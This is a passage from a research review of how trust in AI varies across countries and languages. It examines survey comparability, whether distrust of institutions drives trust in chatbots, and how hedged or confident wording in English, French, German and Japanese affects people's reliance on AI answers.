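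By this standard, the Melbourne study's definition of AI looks risky. Gillespie and colleagues described AI as "machine-based systems that infer from the input they receive" how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. This simplifies an official definition, but it is at least as abstract as the one that confused Gallup's interviewees. Most participants then read a more concrete description of generative AI, healthcare AI or AI in hiring, which should have helped. Trust varied with the use, as 52% were willing to trust AI in healthcare and 42% in hiring. That ten-point difference is more than half the gap between emerging and advanced economies. In a poll that asks only about "AI", two countries could differ by as much because people in one think of hospitals and people in the other think of job applications.

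Gallup's interviewees also resisted choosing whether AI made them "more hopeful or more worried". One woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and a man in South Africa called ChatGPT his company's 15th employee but was also afraid of it. Gallup therefore asked about each feeling in a separate yes-or-no question instead, which may be part of why its results look more positive than Pew Research Center's. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and more people chose that (a median of 42%) than either alternative. Because so many people have mixed feelings, small changes in wording could move a country from the hopeful group to the worried one.

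### Japan

A country's position can depend heavily on the survey question, as Japan's results show. In the Melbourne study, Japan ranked 46th of 47 countries in willingness to trust AI. The Reuters Institute surveyed about 2,000 people each in Japan, Argentina, Denmark, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Half of those who had seen AI-generated search answers said they trusted them. The differences between countries were relatively small, but trust was higher in Japan and lower in the United Kingdom. Among the same six countries in the Melbourne study, however, willingness to trust AI was lowest in Japan and second highest in the United Kingdom, after Argentina.

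Part of the explanation may be what people were judging. Believing an answer about train times takes less trust than being willing to depend on AI and give it personal data. The Melbourne study supports this explanation. When the researchers asked whether AI systems are trustworthy, with questions about accuracy and safety, Japan rose to 33rd place, above Denmark, the United States and France. The participants were the same, so differences in sampling cannot explain the change. Between 2022 and 2024, many Japanese people also seem to have become less willing to depend on AI without coming to think much worse of it. The share willing to rely on it fell from 43% to 21%, the largest drop in any of the 17 countries surveyed in both years, but Japan's average rating of AI's trustworthiness barely moved (from 4.5 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale).

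The Reuters Institute also asked its question only of people who said they had seen an AI search answer in the past week, about 54% of respondents across the six countries. People who dislike AI may be less likely to notice these answers, or may avoid the services that show them.

But neither explanation is complete. Japanese respondents to the Reuters Institute survey were also more positive on most of its other questions, including those about AI in general, so asking about something specific can't fully explain the high result. The two panels may have attracted different kinds of people, or the translations may have differed in tone. The comparison also rests on one round of each survey, about half a year apart. Still, it shows that one ranking isn't enough evidence to call Japan a country that distrusts AI, and other countries' rankings may be just as unreliable.

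### From stated trust to belief in a text

The surveys fit the recalibration view best. The gap between richer and poorer countries probably runs in the direction pollsters report, at least among people who are online, but its size is uncertain and the ranking of individual countries is unreliable. The universal view can explain some of the gap by differences in answering habits and experience with AI. The local view is right that researchers have not shown the scores to be comparable. But its stronger claim, that comparisons are meaningless, is hard to defend because very different surveys agree on where worry is most common.

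In the Melbourne study, people who trusted AI more also said they used it more often, with a correlation of 0.48. Trust scores account for about 23% of the variation in reported use (0.48 squared), but the survey can't show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. A company deciding where to launch a chatbot could reasonably look at these figures.

Survey answers about trust are a poor guide to changes in how much people rely on AI. In the 17 countries surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees who used it at work rose from 54% to 67%. Two in three employees also reported relying on AI output without evaluating it. People evidently rely on AI for reasons other than trust, such as a deadline. Half of the employees in the study felt they would be left behind if they didn't use it.

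People who trust AI answers may still check them. In the Reuters Institute survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The researchers suggest that people may click to learn more rather than to verify, or that they come to trust the answers because the sources support them. Li and Aral recorded actual clicks by American participants and found the same pattern, but it was much weaker. Many survey respondents also said they checked answers about health or politics elsewhere, which a single rating of trust in AI search can't capture.

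The surveys provide the least evidence about credibility judgments, because none of them showed people a text and asked whether it was true. A trust score also cannot show whether people believe right answers more than wrong ones. Countries may differ mainly in this ability, as they did in Arechar and colleagues' experiment with true and false headlines. Researchers would have to show Nigerians and Finns the same chatbot mistakes to find out whether Nigerians are more likely to believe them.

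## Does distrust of institutions lead people to trust AI?

One explanation for higher stated trust in AI in poorer countries, the substitution account, is that people there turn to AI because they have less reason to trust officials and other people. Someone who expects a clerk to want a bribe, or a newspaper to print whatever suits its owner, may prefer to ask a chatbot. The spillover account instead predicts that people who trust institutions will also trust the technology those institutions regulate and use, and that people who distrust institutions will distrust that technology too.

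The answer affects how to read experiments on Americans, who have little trust in their government. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) reports that 17% of Americans trust the government to do what is right, while about 40% of people across a group of mostly rich countries report high trust in theirs. The two questions differ, so the gap is only a rough guide. American participants should believe AI more than otherwise similar people in high-trust countries do if substitution is right, and less if spillover is right.

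### Comparisons between countries

The main evidence for substitution comes from *On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026), which combines the Melbourne survey's data on trust in AI with World Values Survey data on interpersonal trust (trust in other people) for 38 countries. People tend to trust AI more in countries where they trust one another less (correlation −0.346, p = 0.033). The paper interprets this as a sign that AI can compensate where human actors and institutions seem untrustworthy.

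Interpersonal trust accounts for about 12% of the variation between countries in trust in AI (the squared correlation is 0.12). This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 38 countries. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.60 to −0.03, so the relationship could be strong or almost absent. A correlation based on countries' ranks was slightly stronger, at −0.406, so a few extreme countries probably don't explain the result.

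National income might. People in richer countries tend to trust one another more and AI less, which is enough to produce a negative correlation even if neither kind of trust affects the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that income has a correlation of 0.6 with interpersonal trust and −0.6 with trust in AI. If nothing else connects the two, the correlation between them will be:

0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36

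The 38-country comparison found almost exactly this. Checking the result with ranks, or with methods that limit the influence of outliers, does not help rule out this possibility.

The two surveys also reached different people. The World Values Survey uses probability sampling, which selects participants at random. The Melbourne panels had too many graduates in several emerging economies, and graduates trust AI more. This mismatch could itself strengthen the negative correlation.

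Even a solid correlation between interpersonal trust and trust in AI would not show that distrust of institutions matters, because interpersonal trust is different from trust in institutions. Someone who is wary of strangers may have great confidence in the courts, perhaps because the courts offer protection from strangers.

Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, address institutions more directly. They compared the Melbourne results for all 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10 on matters such as elections and civil liberties. On average, people in more democratic countries trusted AI less, were less accepting of its use and rated it as less trustworthy.

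The size of the relationship depends heavily on what else the analysis takes into account. The figures below are Kiss and Rosa-García's estimates multiplied by five, to show the difference in trust, on a seven-point scale, between two countries five points apart on the Democracy Index.

| What the analysis holds constant | Difference in trust in AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.90 |
| Income per person, age, gender and education | −0.47 |
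| AI literacy | −0.26 |
| All of these | −0.22 |

Income and demographic differences account for about half of the original relationship, so they may also explain part of the 38-country correlation. With all controls included, the remaining difference in trust could be due to chance, but the relationships with acceptance and perceived trustworthiness remained statistically significant.

It isn't clear which row to believe. The last analysis uses 11 variables with data from 47 countries, and Kiss and Rosa-García acknowledge the risk of overfitting, where a model matches chance features of the data. Controlling for AI literacy could also hide a real effect. If people in less democratic countries learn to use AI because they find it more helpful than their officials, and then come to trust it, literacy is part of how substitution works.

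However, the results were similar when Kiss and Rosa-García used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, and when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. This makes it less likely that a few authoritarian countries, or the effects of AI on politics, produced the pattern.

But a democracy score measures how a country is governed, and people can trust an undemocratic government. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people who are used to unexplained decisions may demand fewer explanations from AI, and that people who defer to authority may defer to machines. Neither idea requires distrust, and the second is closer to spillover than to substitution.

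Pham and colleagues surveyed 4,004 people in eight European countries and found that people in flawed democracies reported more trust in government bodies and more positive attitudes to AI than people in full democracies did. (The two groups did not differ on a more specific measure of trust in AI.) So people in less democratic countries can trust AI more even when they also trust their institutions more.

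### Chatbots and elected representatives

The most widely repeated figure in this debate comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on a series of online discussions about AI. It reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots. From these results, people around the world seem to be trusting AI in place of institutions.

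However, the 58% seems to come from a question about chatbots alone. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in the fourth round, which had 1,052 participants in 68 countries and seven languages, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. These were separate questions, so the results don't show that 58% ranked the chatbot higher, since some of them may trust their representatives just as much.

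More importantly, the overall figures, 58% trusting their chatbot and 28% trusting elected officials, are compatible with both spillover and substitution. If everyone who trusts officials also trusts their chatbot, then 42% of those who don't trust officials trust their chatbot, which is strong spillover. If nobody trusts both, that share is 81%, which is strong substitution. Telling the two apart would require cross-tabulating the answers, preferably within each country.

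The sample is also a problem because it excludes people who are offline and makes it hard for anyone who reads poorly to take part. The Collective Intelligence Project describes it as a "representative sample of the globe", but *Global Dialogues* explains that the Project recruits participants through Prolific and holds the sessions on a website called Remesh.

In *The Global Representativeness Index*, Hadfield (2026), writing from inside the Project, measured how closely its samples match the make-up of the world population. A score of 1 on the index means a perfect match. When Hadfield divided people by country, gender and age, the seven rounds averaged 0.34, so on average about two-thirds of a sample was in the wrong group. A well-chosen sample of 1,000 could score about 0.79, since it is too small to match the world perfectly across so many groups.

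Researchers can correct for this by giving underrepresented groups more weight, but the results become less precise. Hadfield estimates that a typical round of just over 1,000 people would then be about as informative as a random sample of 189. The margin of error around 58% would grow from about 3 percentage points to about 7. Rural people are so scarce in the data that weighting by country and by urban or rural residence leaves the equivalent of only 96 people.

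Chatbots look less exceptional in other surveys. In the six countries that the Reuters Institute surveyed in 2025, an average of 29% of people said they trusted ChatGPT and 18% said they trusted Gemini. In a November 2025 poll of 1,501 Americans by the public relations firm Proof Strategies, 37% trusted AI searches to provide reliable information, compared with 51% for local television and 31% for the US government, according to Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?*. In Britain, people generally trusted AI answers less than experts, online search or friends and family, but more than newspapers and television, according to *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026).

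Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. An elected representative has to act for thousands of people who disagree, whereas a chatbot answers one person at a time and is usually agreeable. Asking which acts "in your best interests" therefore favours the chatbot. Asking which gives reliable information is a fairer comparison, and more relevant to whether people believe AI text.

People who prefer AI to politicians may still not want it to decide for them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37% of Global Dialogues participants thought AI could make better decisions for them than their political representatives. But only 3.7% would let AI make the actual choice, according to CleanTechnica. If people are substituting AI for institutions, they seem to be doing so much more for advice than for decisions.

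### Comparisons between individuals

Both accounts concern individual psychology, so testing them requires data on individuals. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. These included lower costs, fair treatment and protection of personal data. On average across the member countries, 35% were confident about none of the six and 22% about five or six.

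*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026) reports that people who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI. But optimism was not consistently higher in countries with high trust in public institutions than in countries with low trust, so a comparison of countries would have missed the relationship among individuals.

This result supports spillover, but less strongly than it first appears to, because the question was about AI used by government. It shows that distrust of a government extends to the AI that government uses, which is a narrower claim than spillover to AI in general. A man who thinks his tax office is incompetent will expect it to be incompetent with AI as well, but he may still believe a chatbot's answer about tax law. He might even have gone to the chatbot because he doesn't trust the tax office.

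Rating habits could also create some of the relationship, because the OECD measured confidence in AI and trust in government on the same 0-to-10 scale. But the pattern by age suggests that rating habits and general trust do not fully explain it. The share who were confident about none of the outcomes rose from 24% among people under 30 to 41% among those aged 50 or over, even though older people trusted their national government slightly more.

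When the researchers analysed many views about government together, trust in the national government and the civil service was modestly related to optimism about AI. The strongest predictor by far was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. The survey can't show that expecting good regulation causes people to worry less about AI, though that is plausible.

Trust in technology companies may also carry over to their AI. *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026) found a close relationship between trust in AI and trust in the companies that develop it, according to Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers*. This is compatible with the Global Dialogues, in which 55% trusted chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. More people can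 trust chatbots than trust the companies, while those who trust the companies are still the most likely to trust chatbots.

### How both patterns can be true

Even if people who trust institutions more also trust AI more within every country, countries with higher average trust in institutions can have lower average trust in AI. The invented example below has three countries with three people in each, who rate both kinds of trust from 0 to 10.

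| Country (invented) | Trust in institutions | Trust in AI | Country averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2, 3, 4 | 6.5, 7.0, 7.5 | 3 and 7.0 |
| Country B | 4, 5, 6 | 5.0, 5.5, 6.0 | 5 and 5.5 |
| Country C | 6, 7, 8 | 3.5, 4.0, 4.5 | 7 and 4.0 |

Within each country, a person with one more point of trust in institutions has half a point more trust in AI. This is spillover, in which trust in institutions extends to AI. But between countries, each extra point of average trust in institutions goes with 0.75 points less average trust in AI, and the country with the lowest average trust in institutions has the highest average trust in AI. This looks like substitution, in which people trust AI in place of institutions.

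If a researcher pools all nine people and ignores which country they live in, trust in AI appears to fall by half a point for every extra point of trust in institutions. This is the opposite of the relationship within each country.

The reason is that the countries have different starting points:

trust in AI = country's starting point + 0.5 × trust in institutions

The starting point is 5.5 in Country A, 3.0 in Country B and 0.5 in Country C. Differences in income, experience with AI or the kind of people who join online panels could produce these gaps. Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

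Substitution could still explain part of the difference between countries. Where public offices work badly, a chatbot may be useful to everyone, including people who trust officials, and this would raise trust in AI across the whole country. Comparing people within that country could not detect the effect, because they all live with the same offices. The OECD's result therefore does not refute substitution, but the 38-country correlation is weak evidence for it.

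### Belief in answers about policy

The studies so far asked people about AI or its uses in general. *Understanding Trust in AI as an Information Source* (Hazra and Serra-Garcia, 2025) reports an experiment that measured how far participants trusted a language model's answers to questions relevant to public policy. It included more than 2,900 people in 11 countries. Trust in particular answers is much closer to a credibility judgment than a rating of "AI" is.

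Participants in high-income countries trusted the model less than those in low- and middle-income countries. The difference was especially large among people with less education and people with right-leaning political views. Pollsters find the same gap between countries in stated trust. Because the gap also appears when people have actual answers to consider, it is harder to attribute to what the term "AI" brings to mind.

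Hazra and Serra-Garcia then compared these patterns with World Values Survey data on other kinds of trust. Trust in the model closely followed trust in traditional information sources, but not generalized trust, which is trust in people at large. This counts against the simplest version of substitution, in which people believe chatbots because they have given up on the press. It fits a form of spillover in which people treat the model as one more source of information and trust it about as much as the others.

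The studies could also be reconciled if trust in strangers and trust in information sources vary separately across countries. People in some countries may distrust strangers but readily trust information sources. They would then trust AI more than people in high-trust societies do, as the 38-country comparison found, without using it to replace anything they distrust.

The comparison is between groups and can't show whether the individuals who believed the model were the ones who trusted newspapers, because the World Values Survey interviewed different people. With only eleven countries, a correlation between country averages also has to exceed about 0.60 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test. And the questions were about policy, where politics is most likely to affect belief. A right-leaning participant might doubt a model's answer about immigration but accept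 its answer about removing a stain.

Payment and language also affect how such results should be interpreted. Participants who earn more for judging an answer correctly have a reason to report what they really believe, while those who earn a flat fee lose no money by being polite or making a political point. If an experiment runs only in English, its participants in poorer countries will be people who read English well, and they may differ from their compatriots in education and in which news they trust. If it runs in local languages, the model's answers may be better in some countries than in others, which could explain differences in how much participants believe them.

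The evidence favours spillover among individuals, at least in rich countries and for institutions connected with the AI. This is consistent with both the universal and the recalibration views, because no study described here gives comparable estimates of the relationship's strength in many countries. The role of education and politics seems to transfer less well, since Hazra and Serra-Garcia found the greatest distrust in particular groups in high-income countries. All of this evidence comes from people who can complete a survey or an experiment, mostly online. There is almost no evidence about people who speak only a low-resource language or who live in oral cultures.

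### A study that would separate the accounts

A better survey would ask people in many countries how much they trust both AI and institutions, and compare each person with others in the same country. People who trust institutions less than their compatriots do should trust AI more under substitution and less under spillover. The survey would need separate questions about chatbots and government AI, because distrust of officials could push people towards chatbots and away from government AI.

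Some researchers already collect most of the data this requires. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI policy by researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Stockholm University, uses seven-point scales to measure people's confidence in their government, the United Nations and technology companies, and their trust in other people. But these questions come after the study's experimental treatment, which might have changed the answers.

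Even a survey like this could not show that distrust causes people to trust AI. Educated people in the OECD survey trusted government more and were more optimistic about its use of AI, so education could explain part of the relationship between the two. To test for a cause, researchers would have to change people's trust in an institution and see whether their belief in AI changes too.

Researchers could test whether distrust of institutions leads people to trust AI by choosing a local health authority with a mixed record and randomly showing participants a true report of either something it did well or something it did badly. All participants would then judge the same chatbot answers about health, some right and some wrong. The result would be substitution if the bad report raises belief in the chatbot's answers, and spillover if it lowers that belief. Researchers could pay participants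 for accurate judgments, as in the experiments Irlenbusch reviews. Including wrong answers would show whether distrust makes people more careful or just more willing to believe a different source.

The participants should judge the chatbot's answers separately, before choosing between the chatbot and the health authority. Otherwise, the bad report could push them towards the chatbot just by making the authority look worse, even if they believed the chatbot no more than before.

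To reach people who cannot read, researchers would have to do this aloud and in person. But someone who distrusts institutions may also distrust an unfamiliar interviewer who seems to work for one. If the respondent gives guarded answers to every question, the results will look like spillover whatever she thinks of the chatbot. Interviewers whom people in the area already know would reduce this problem, but respondents might then say what they think a neighbour wants to hear.

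## Does a hedge mean the same thing in another language?

The American readers in Li and Aral's experiment believed an answer less when orange highlighting marked parts of it as doubtful. Chatbots usually express doubt in words, with hedges such as "I think". A hedge protects readers from a wrong answer only if they take it as a warning. Whether they do may depend on how people use hedges in their language.

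### How languages express doubt

Linguists have found that speakers of some languages hedge more than speakers of others. In the research that Rathi and colleagues review, Japanese speakers routinely use weak expressions such as "I think" and "maybe". English and French speakers mostly use moderate ones such as "I'm pretty sure", and German and Mandarin speakers use more confident ones.

Doubt can also be part of the grammar. A Turkish speaker describing a past event chooses between two verb endings. Traditionally, -DI marks events the speaker saw or will vouch for, and -mIş marks events the speaker inferred or heard about. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to supply the missing last word in sentences reporting news from either a trustworthy source, such as a text alert from the council, or a less trustworthy one,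 such as the lady next door. Among responses with one of the two endings, 68% used -DI after a trustworthy source and 52% after a less trustworthy one. Ten language models did not reliably make this adjustment, and one did the reverse. A list of translated English hedges would miss this signal.

A hedge may also express politeness. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a small model trained on Classical Chinese, a language in which "this foolish minister does not know" is a polite formula. Phrases expressing uncertainty appeared in 8.3% of the model's answers on topics its training covered and in 3.5% of its answers on unfamiliar ones. A reader who took these phrases as warnings would have trusted the answers on familiar topics less.

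Readers also interpret translated expressions of probability differently. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) asked 194 psychology students, and then 185 people in parks, in Britain and China what probability they attached to phrases from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Both times, the median Chinese estimate for the translation of "likely" was 50%. For all the phrases except "as likely as not", Chinese students' estimates were on average 20 points away from 50%, compared with 32 points for British students. In the parks, the averages were 19 points for Chinese participants and 24 for British participants. Bad translation added to the confusion, because the panel's Chinese report used a word for "unlikely" that means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students took it to mean a probability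 of zero.

In *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* (2003), Doupnik and Richter tried to separate the effect of translation from that of the reader's background. They compared American accountants with two groups of German-speaking accountants, one reading uncertainty expressions in German and the other in English. Both translation and background made a difference, but background affected more of the expressions. Readers from different backgrounds may therefore interpret a hedge differently even when it is perfectly translated.

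People who share a language also disagree about what a hedge means. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of "likely", which one person may take to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%. The average difference between two languages is therefore a poor guide to how any one reader will interpret a hedge.

Adding numbers to hedges helps somewhat. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, researchers asked 10,000 people in 24 countries about the climate panel's hedges. When people saw only the words, 27% understood them as the panel intended, compared with 40% when they also saw the numerical probabilities.

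### A test of reliance in English

These studies measured how people use or interpret words, not whether they act on an answer. *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured reliance with a trivia game developed from one in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). Participants saw a question, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?", and the start of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", with the answer hidden. They then chose whether to rely on the agent or look the answer up later. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one and scored nothing for looking it up. The points did not affect their pay.

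Zhou and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States for each of three experiments. Hiding the answer and asking hard questions kept participants from using their own knowledge, so their choices depended mainly on the wording. In one experiment, participants relied on a usually confident agent's surest phrases 95% of the time, and on a usually unsure agent's weakest phrases 10% of the time.

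Both agents also used the same moderate phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...". Participants relied on these about five percentage points more often when they came from the agent that usually sounded unsure. People seem to judge a phrase against the speaker's habits. If they also judge it against what is normal in a language, a hedge should put readers off less in languages where hedging is common.

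### The same people in two languages

Rathi and colleagues first measured how often models are wrong when they sound confident in each language, then how often people rely on confident wording.

For the first stage, the researchers asked ten native or fluent speakers of each language to write five expressions of certainty and five of uncertainty. They put the ten most common expressions into worked examples and asked three models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, to answer multiple-choice questions in the same way. The 7,494 questions came from a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and each model answered them three times in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin.

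Three people per language then rated, on a seven-point scale, how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded. The researchers counted ratings of 1 or 2 as weak, 3 to 5 as moderate and 6 or 7 as strong, and gave each phrase the category that the majority of its ratings fell into. Agreement between raters was only fair to moderate. The researchers labelled the Llama models' phrases with classifiers trained on these ratings.

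GPT-4o's wording broadly followed the way each language usually expresses certainty. Among answers with a marker of certainty or uncertainty, 59% of the Japanese ones used weak wording, while 42% of the English ones, 53% of the German ones and 80% of the Mandarin ones used strong wording. But confident answers were wrong more often in every other language than in English, and most often in Mandarin, at about 18%.

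For the reliance stage, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese through Prolific. All rated their proficiency as advanced or better. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, in random order. As in the American game, they saw only the start of each reply and chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves. Each set of 30 replies contained five strong phrases, 15 moderate ones, five weak ones and five plain statements such as "The answer is...". Rathi and colleagues left out Mandarin because the models rarely produced weak phrases in it.

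The study's main strength is that it compares each person with themselves, since a generally trusting person will tend to be trusting in both languages. In all four languages, participants relied more on strong phrases than on moderate or weak ones. But Japanese bilinguals relied more on every kind of marked answer, including hedged ones, in Japanese than in English. German bilinguals relied less on strong phrases in German than in English, and French bilinguals showed little difference between the two languages.

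### Calculating the risk

Rathi and colleagues combine the two stages into a measure called overreliance risk:

overreliance risk = reliance rate on confident wording × share of confident answers that are wrong

If people rely on confident wording 80% of the time, and 10% of confident answers are wrong, then people rely on a wrong answer in 8% of the cases where the model sounds confident. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The last column shows the risk a researcher would estimate by assuming that everyone relied on confident wording as often as participants did in English.

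| Language | Reliance on confident wording | Confident answers that are wrong | Overreliance risk | Risk using the English reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.34% | 11.26% | 7.47% | 7.47% |
| French | 54.54% | 15.97% | 8.71% | 10.59% |
| German | 61.90% | 15.42% | 9.55% | 10.23% |
| Japanese | 78.91% | 14.85% | 11.72% | 9.85% |

The Japanese risk is 1.57 times the English one. Readers and the model both contribute to this ratio:

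readers: 78.91 ÷ 66.34 = 1.19

model errors: 14.85 ÷ 11.26 = 1.32

both: 1.19 × 1.32 = 1.57

So the model's errors account for more of the gap than the readers do. Much of this is because GPT-4o did worse on the test in Japanese. It got about 23% of all questions wrong in Japanese and 19% in English, a ratio of 1.20. With the smaller Llama model, 38% of confident English answers and 70% of confident Japanese answers were wrong. The Japanese risk for that model was 2.18 times the English risk, although the readers still contributed a factor of 1.19.

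Using the English reliance rate would give a risk of 9.85% for Japanese instead of 11.72%, and 10.59% for French instead of 8.71%. A developer who measured errors in each language but tested reliance only in English would therefore underestimate the risk for Japanese readers, overestimate it for French readers, and wrongly rank French as the riskiest language.

### How well the figures hold up

The formula combines a rate of reliance on geography answers with error rates from a test that includes medicine, law and physics. Zhou and colleagues found that American participants relied on confident wording 90% of the time in mathematics and 83% in law, so reliance may differ for the test's other subjects. Multiplying the rates also assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether they are right or wrong. This had to be true in the game, where nobody could see the answer, but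 elsewhere a reader who knows some law may notice a confident mistake about it.

A direct test would show people wrong answers and count how many they accept. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) did this with community health workers (ASHAs), who accepted 61.7% of a chatbot's wrong answers when the situation was ambiguous. The study found that the way the chatbot framed its advice affected how well people resisted its mistakes, but it did not test hedges.

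The English reliance rate is also a problem because it pools all three bilingual groups. French bilinguals relied on confident wording in French only 54.54% of the time, but they treated English markers about the same way, so the table's gap between French and English may reflect who these readers were more than which language they were reading. If their English rate was also 54.54%, the other two groups must have averaged about 72% in English to produce the pooled rate of 66.34%. If the Japanese group's English rate was 72%, the readers' contribution to the Japanese risk would fall from 1.19 to 1.09. These group rates are guesses, but they show that 1.19 is uncertain even within this experiment.

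Reliance also differed between the two English experiments. Americans in the earlier games relied on confident wording 83 to 95% of the time, compared with 66% for the bilinguals. The comparison is rough because the phrases and conditions differed, but the gap is at least as large as the one between English and Japanese. A reliance rate measured on Americans may not apply even to other people reading English.

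Each language had only five strong phrases, so the gap between languages may partly reflect which phrases were chosen, a worry Yarkoni raised about psychology in general. If reliance varies between strong phrases with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of five has a standard error of 10 ÷ √5, or about 4.5 points. The difference between two languages then has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is half of the 12.6-point gap between Japanese and English.

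The phrases in each category also differed in literal meaning. Common weak phrases in GPT-4o's English answers included "it could be" and "it might be", while a common weak phrase in Japanese translates as "I think it's". German raters put "es ist wahrscheinlich" ("it is probable") in the weak category, but English raters put "it is likely" in the moderate one. Japanese readers may have relied more on weak phrases partly because those phrases expressed more certainty. Still, Japanese raters rated "I think" as weak, which is evidence that a marker can change in strength when translated.

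Rathi and colleagues argue that greater reliance on Japanese answers cancels out the protection that extra hedging would give. Their formula cannot show this because it gives the risk per confident answer and leaves out how often the model sounds confident. In English, 42% of marked answers were confident, so about 3.1% of all marked answers would be confident, wrong and relied on (0.42 × 7.47%). In Japanese, 59% were weak, so at most 41% were confident and the figure is at most 4.8%. The Japanese figure would be lower than the English one if fewer than about 27% of marked answers were confident. A full comparison would also have to include wrong answers with weak or moderate wording.

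The models hedged because the researchers asked them to. Even then, GPT-4o followed the instructions and produced a marker in only 29% of its English answers and 77% of its Japanese ones, and the researchers discarded the rest. If the difficulty of a question affected whether the model produced a marker, and did so differently in each language, the error rates are not comparable. The discarded answers may also include the most dangerous ones, those with no marker, because earlier research found that people rely on plain statements even more than on confident ones.

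All three models date from 2024, and newer ones make far fewer mistakes, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest. The reliance rates may stay accurate longer because they depend on readers, though people's habits with chatbots are also changing.

The participants were fluent bilinguals who took paid studies online. A Japanese speaker with advanced English may have absorbed English habits of reading hedges, which would make the two languages look more alike than they are for someone who reads only Japanese. Many bilingual people also rarely use AI in their first language. In *RealityTest* (2026), most participants whose main language was Hindi said they used AI in English, whereas Spanish speakers used Spanish. The 42 students in *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), mostly from Curaçao and Aruba, generally preferred Papiamentu with family and friends, Dutch at university and English with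 AI. Such people are the easiest to recruit for a bilingual experiment, but they may be the least affected by how hedges are worded in their first language.

### Newer evidence

No one seems to have repeated the bilingual reliance task in other languages. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) is the closest follow-up, covering English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Mandarin and Hindi. A model wrote answers at four levels of certainty, and ten native speakers of each language judged 80 of them. For each answer, the raters gave the lowest and highest probability of being right that the AI seemed to assign to it.

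Ratings differed between languages at every level of certainty, especially for the most and least certain phrases. Italian and Hindi raters heard more confidence in the doubtful phrases than most other groups did. Japanese raters heard less confidence in the confident phrases than every other group did, and they also disagreed more among themselves. For 25% of the Japanese phrases, the raters' ranges split into two groups that did not overlap, compared with about 14% of the English phrases. One such Japanese phrase was a double hedge that translates as "I can't assert it, but it may be a". Some raters apparently thought it expressed almost no confidence, and others a modest amount.

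Different questions may explain why the Japanese result appears to contradict Rathi and colleagues, who found that participants relied more on confident wording in Japanese than in English. Terranova and colleagues asked how sure the AI seemed, while Rathi and colleagues asked whether people would use its answer. A reader may find a phrase only fairly confident and still act on it, because in Japanese even someone who knows the answer might speak that way. If so, confidence ratings are a poor substitute for a reliance test. A simpler possible explanation is that the two studies used different phrases and participants.

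With so few raters, two or three unusually generous ones could shift a language's average. The attention checks are a greater concern. Terranova and colleagues excluded anyone who gave a highly confident phrase a minimum below 40% or a very doubtful one a maximum above 60%. This rule removes careless raters, but also careful ones who understand the phrases differently, and the study was trying to find such differences. The checks removed three of the ten Hindi raters, two of the ten Chinese and one of the ten Japanese, but none of the English, French, German or Italian ones. The true differences between languages may therefore be larger than reported.

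Numbers may be easier than hedges to understand in every language and still mislead readers about how often a model is right. A percentage needs little translation, and numbers helped readers of the climate reports. But Terranova and colleagues also compared ways of measuring confidence in 23 versions of openly available models, and the percentages that models stated matched their accuracy worst. The models' hedges, converted into probabilities from the human ratings, matched it more closely.

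### What transfers

The reliance results favour the recalibration view for the four languages tested. In English, French, German and Japanese, people relied less on weak phrases than on strong ones. But the same people relied more on every kind of marked answer in Japanese than in English, so the level of reliance does not transfer from English to Japanese.

It is less clear whether the size of a hedge's effect transfers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rely on strong phrases 66% of the time and weak ones 20% in English, and 79% and 33% in Japanese. Reliance is 13 points higher in Japanese, but replacing a strong phrase with a weak one lowers it by 46 points in both languages. Comparing marked answers with plain ones gives the recalibration view more support. Rathi and colleagues report higher reliance in Japanese for marked answers, but not for plain ones. If reliance on plain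 answers is about the same in both languages, adding a hedge to a plain answer lowers reliance less in Japanese.

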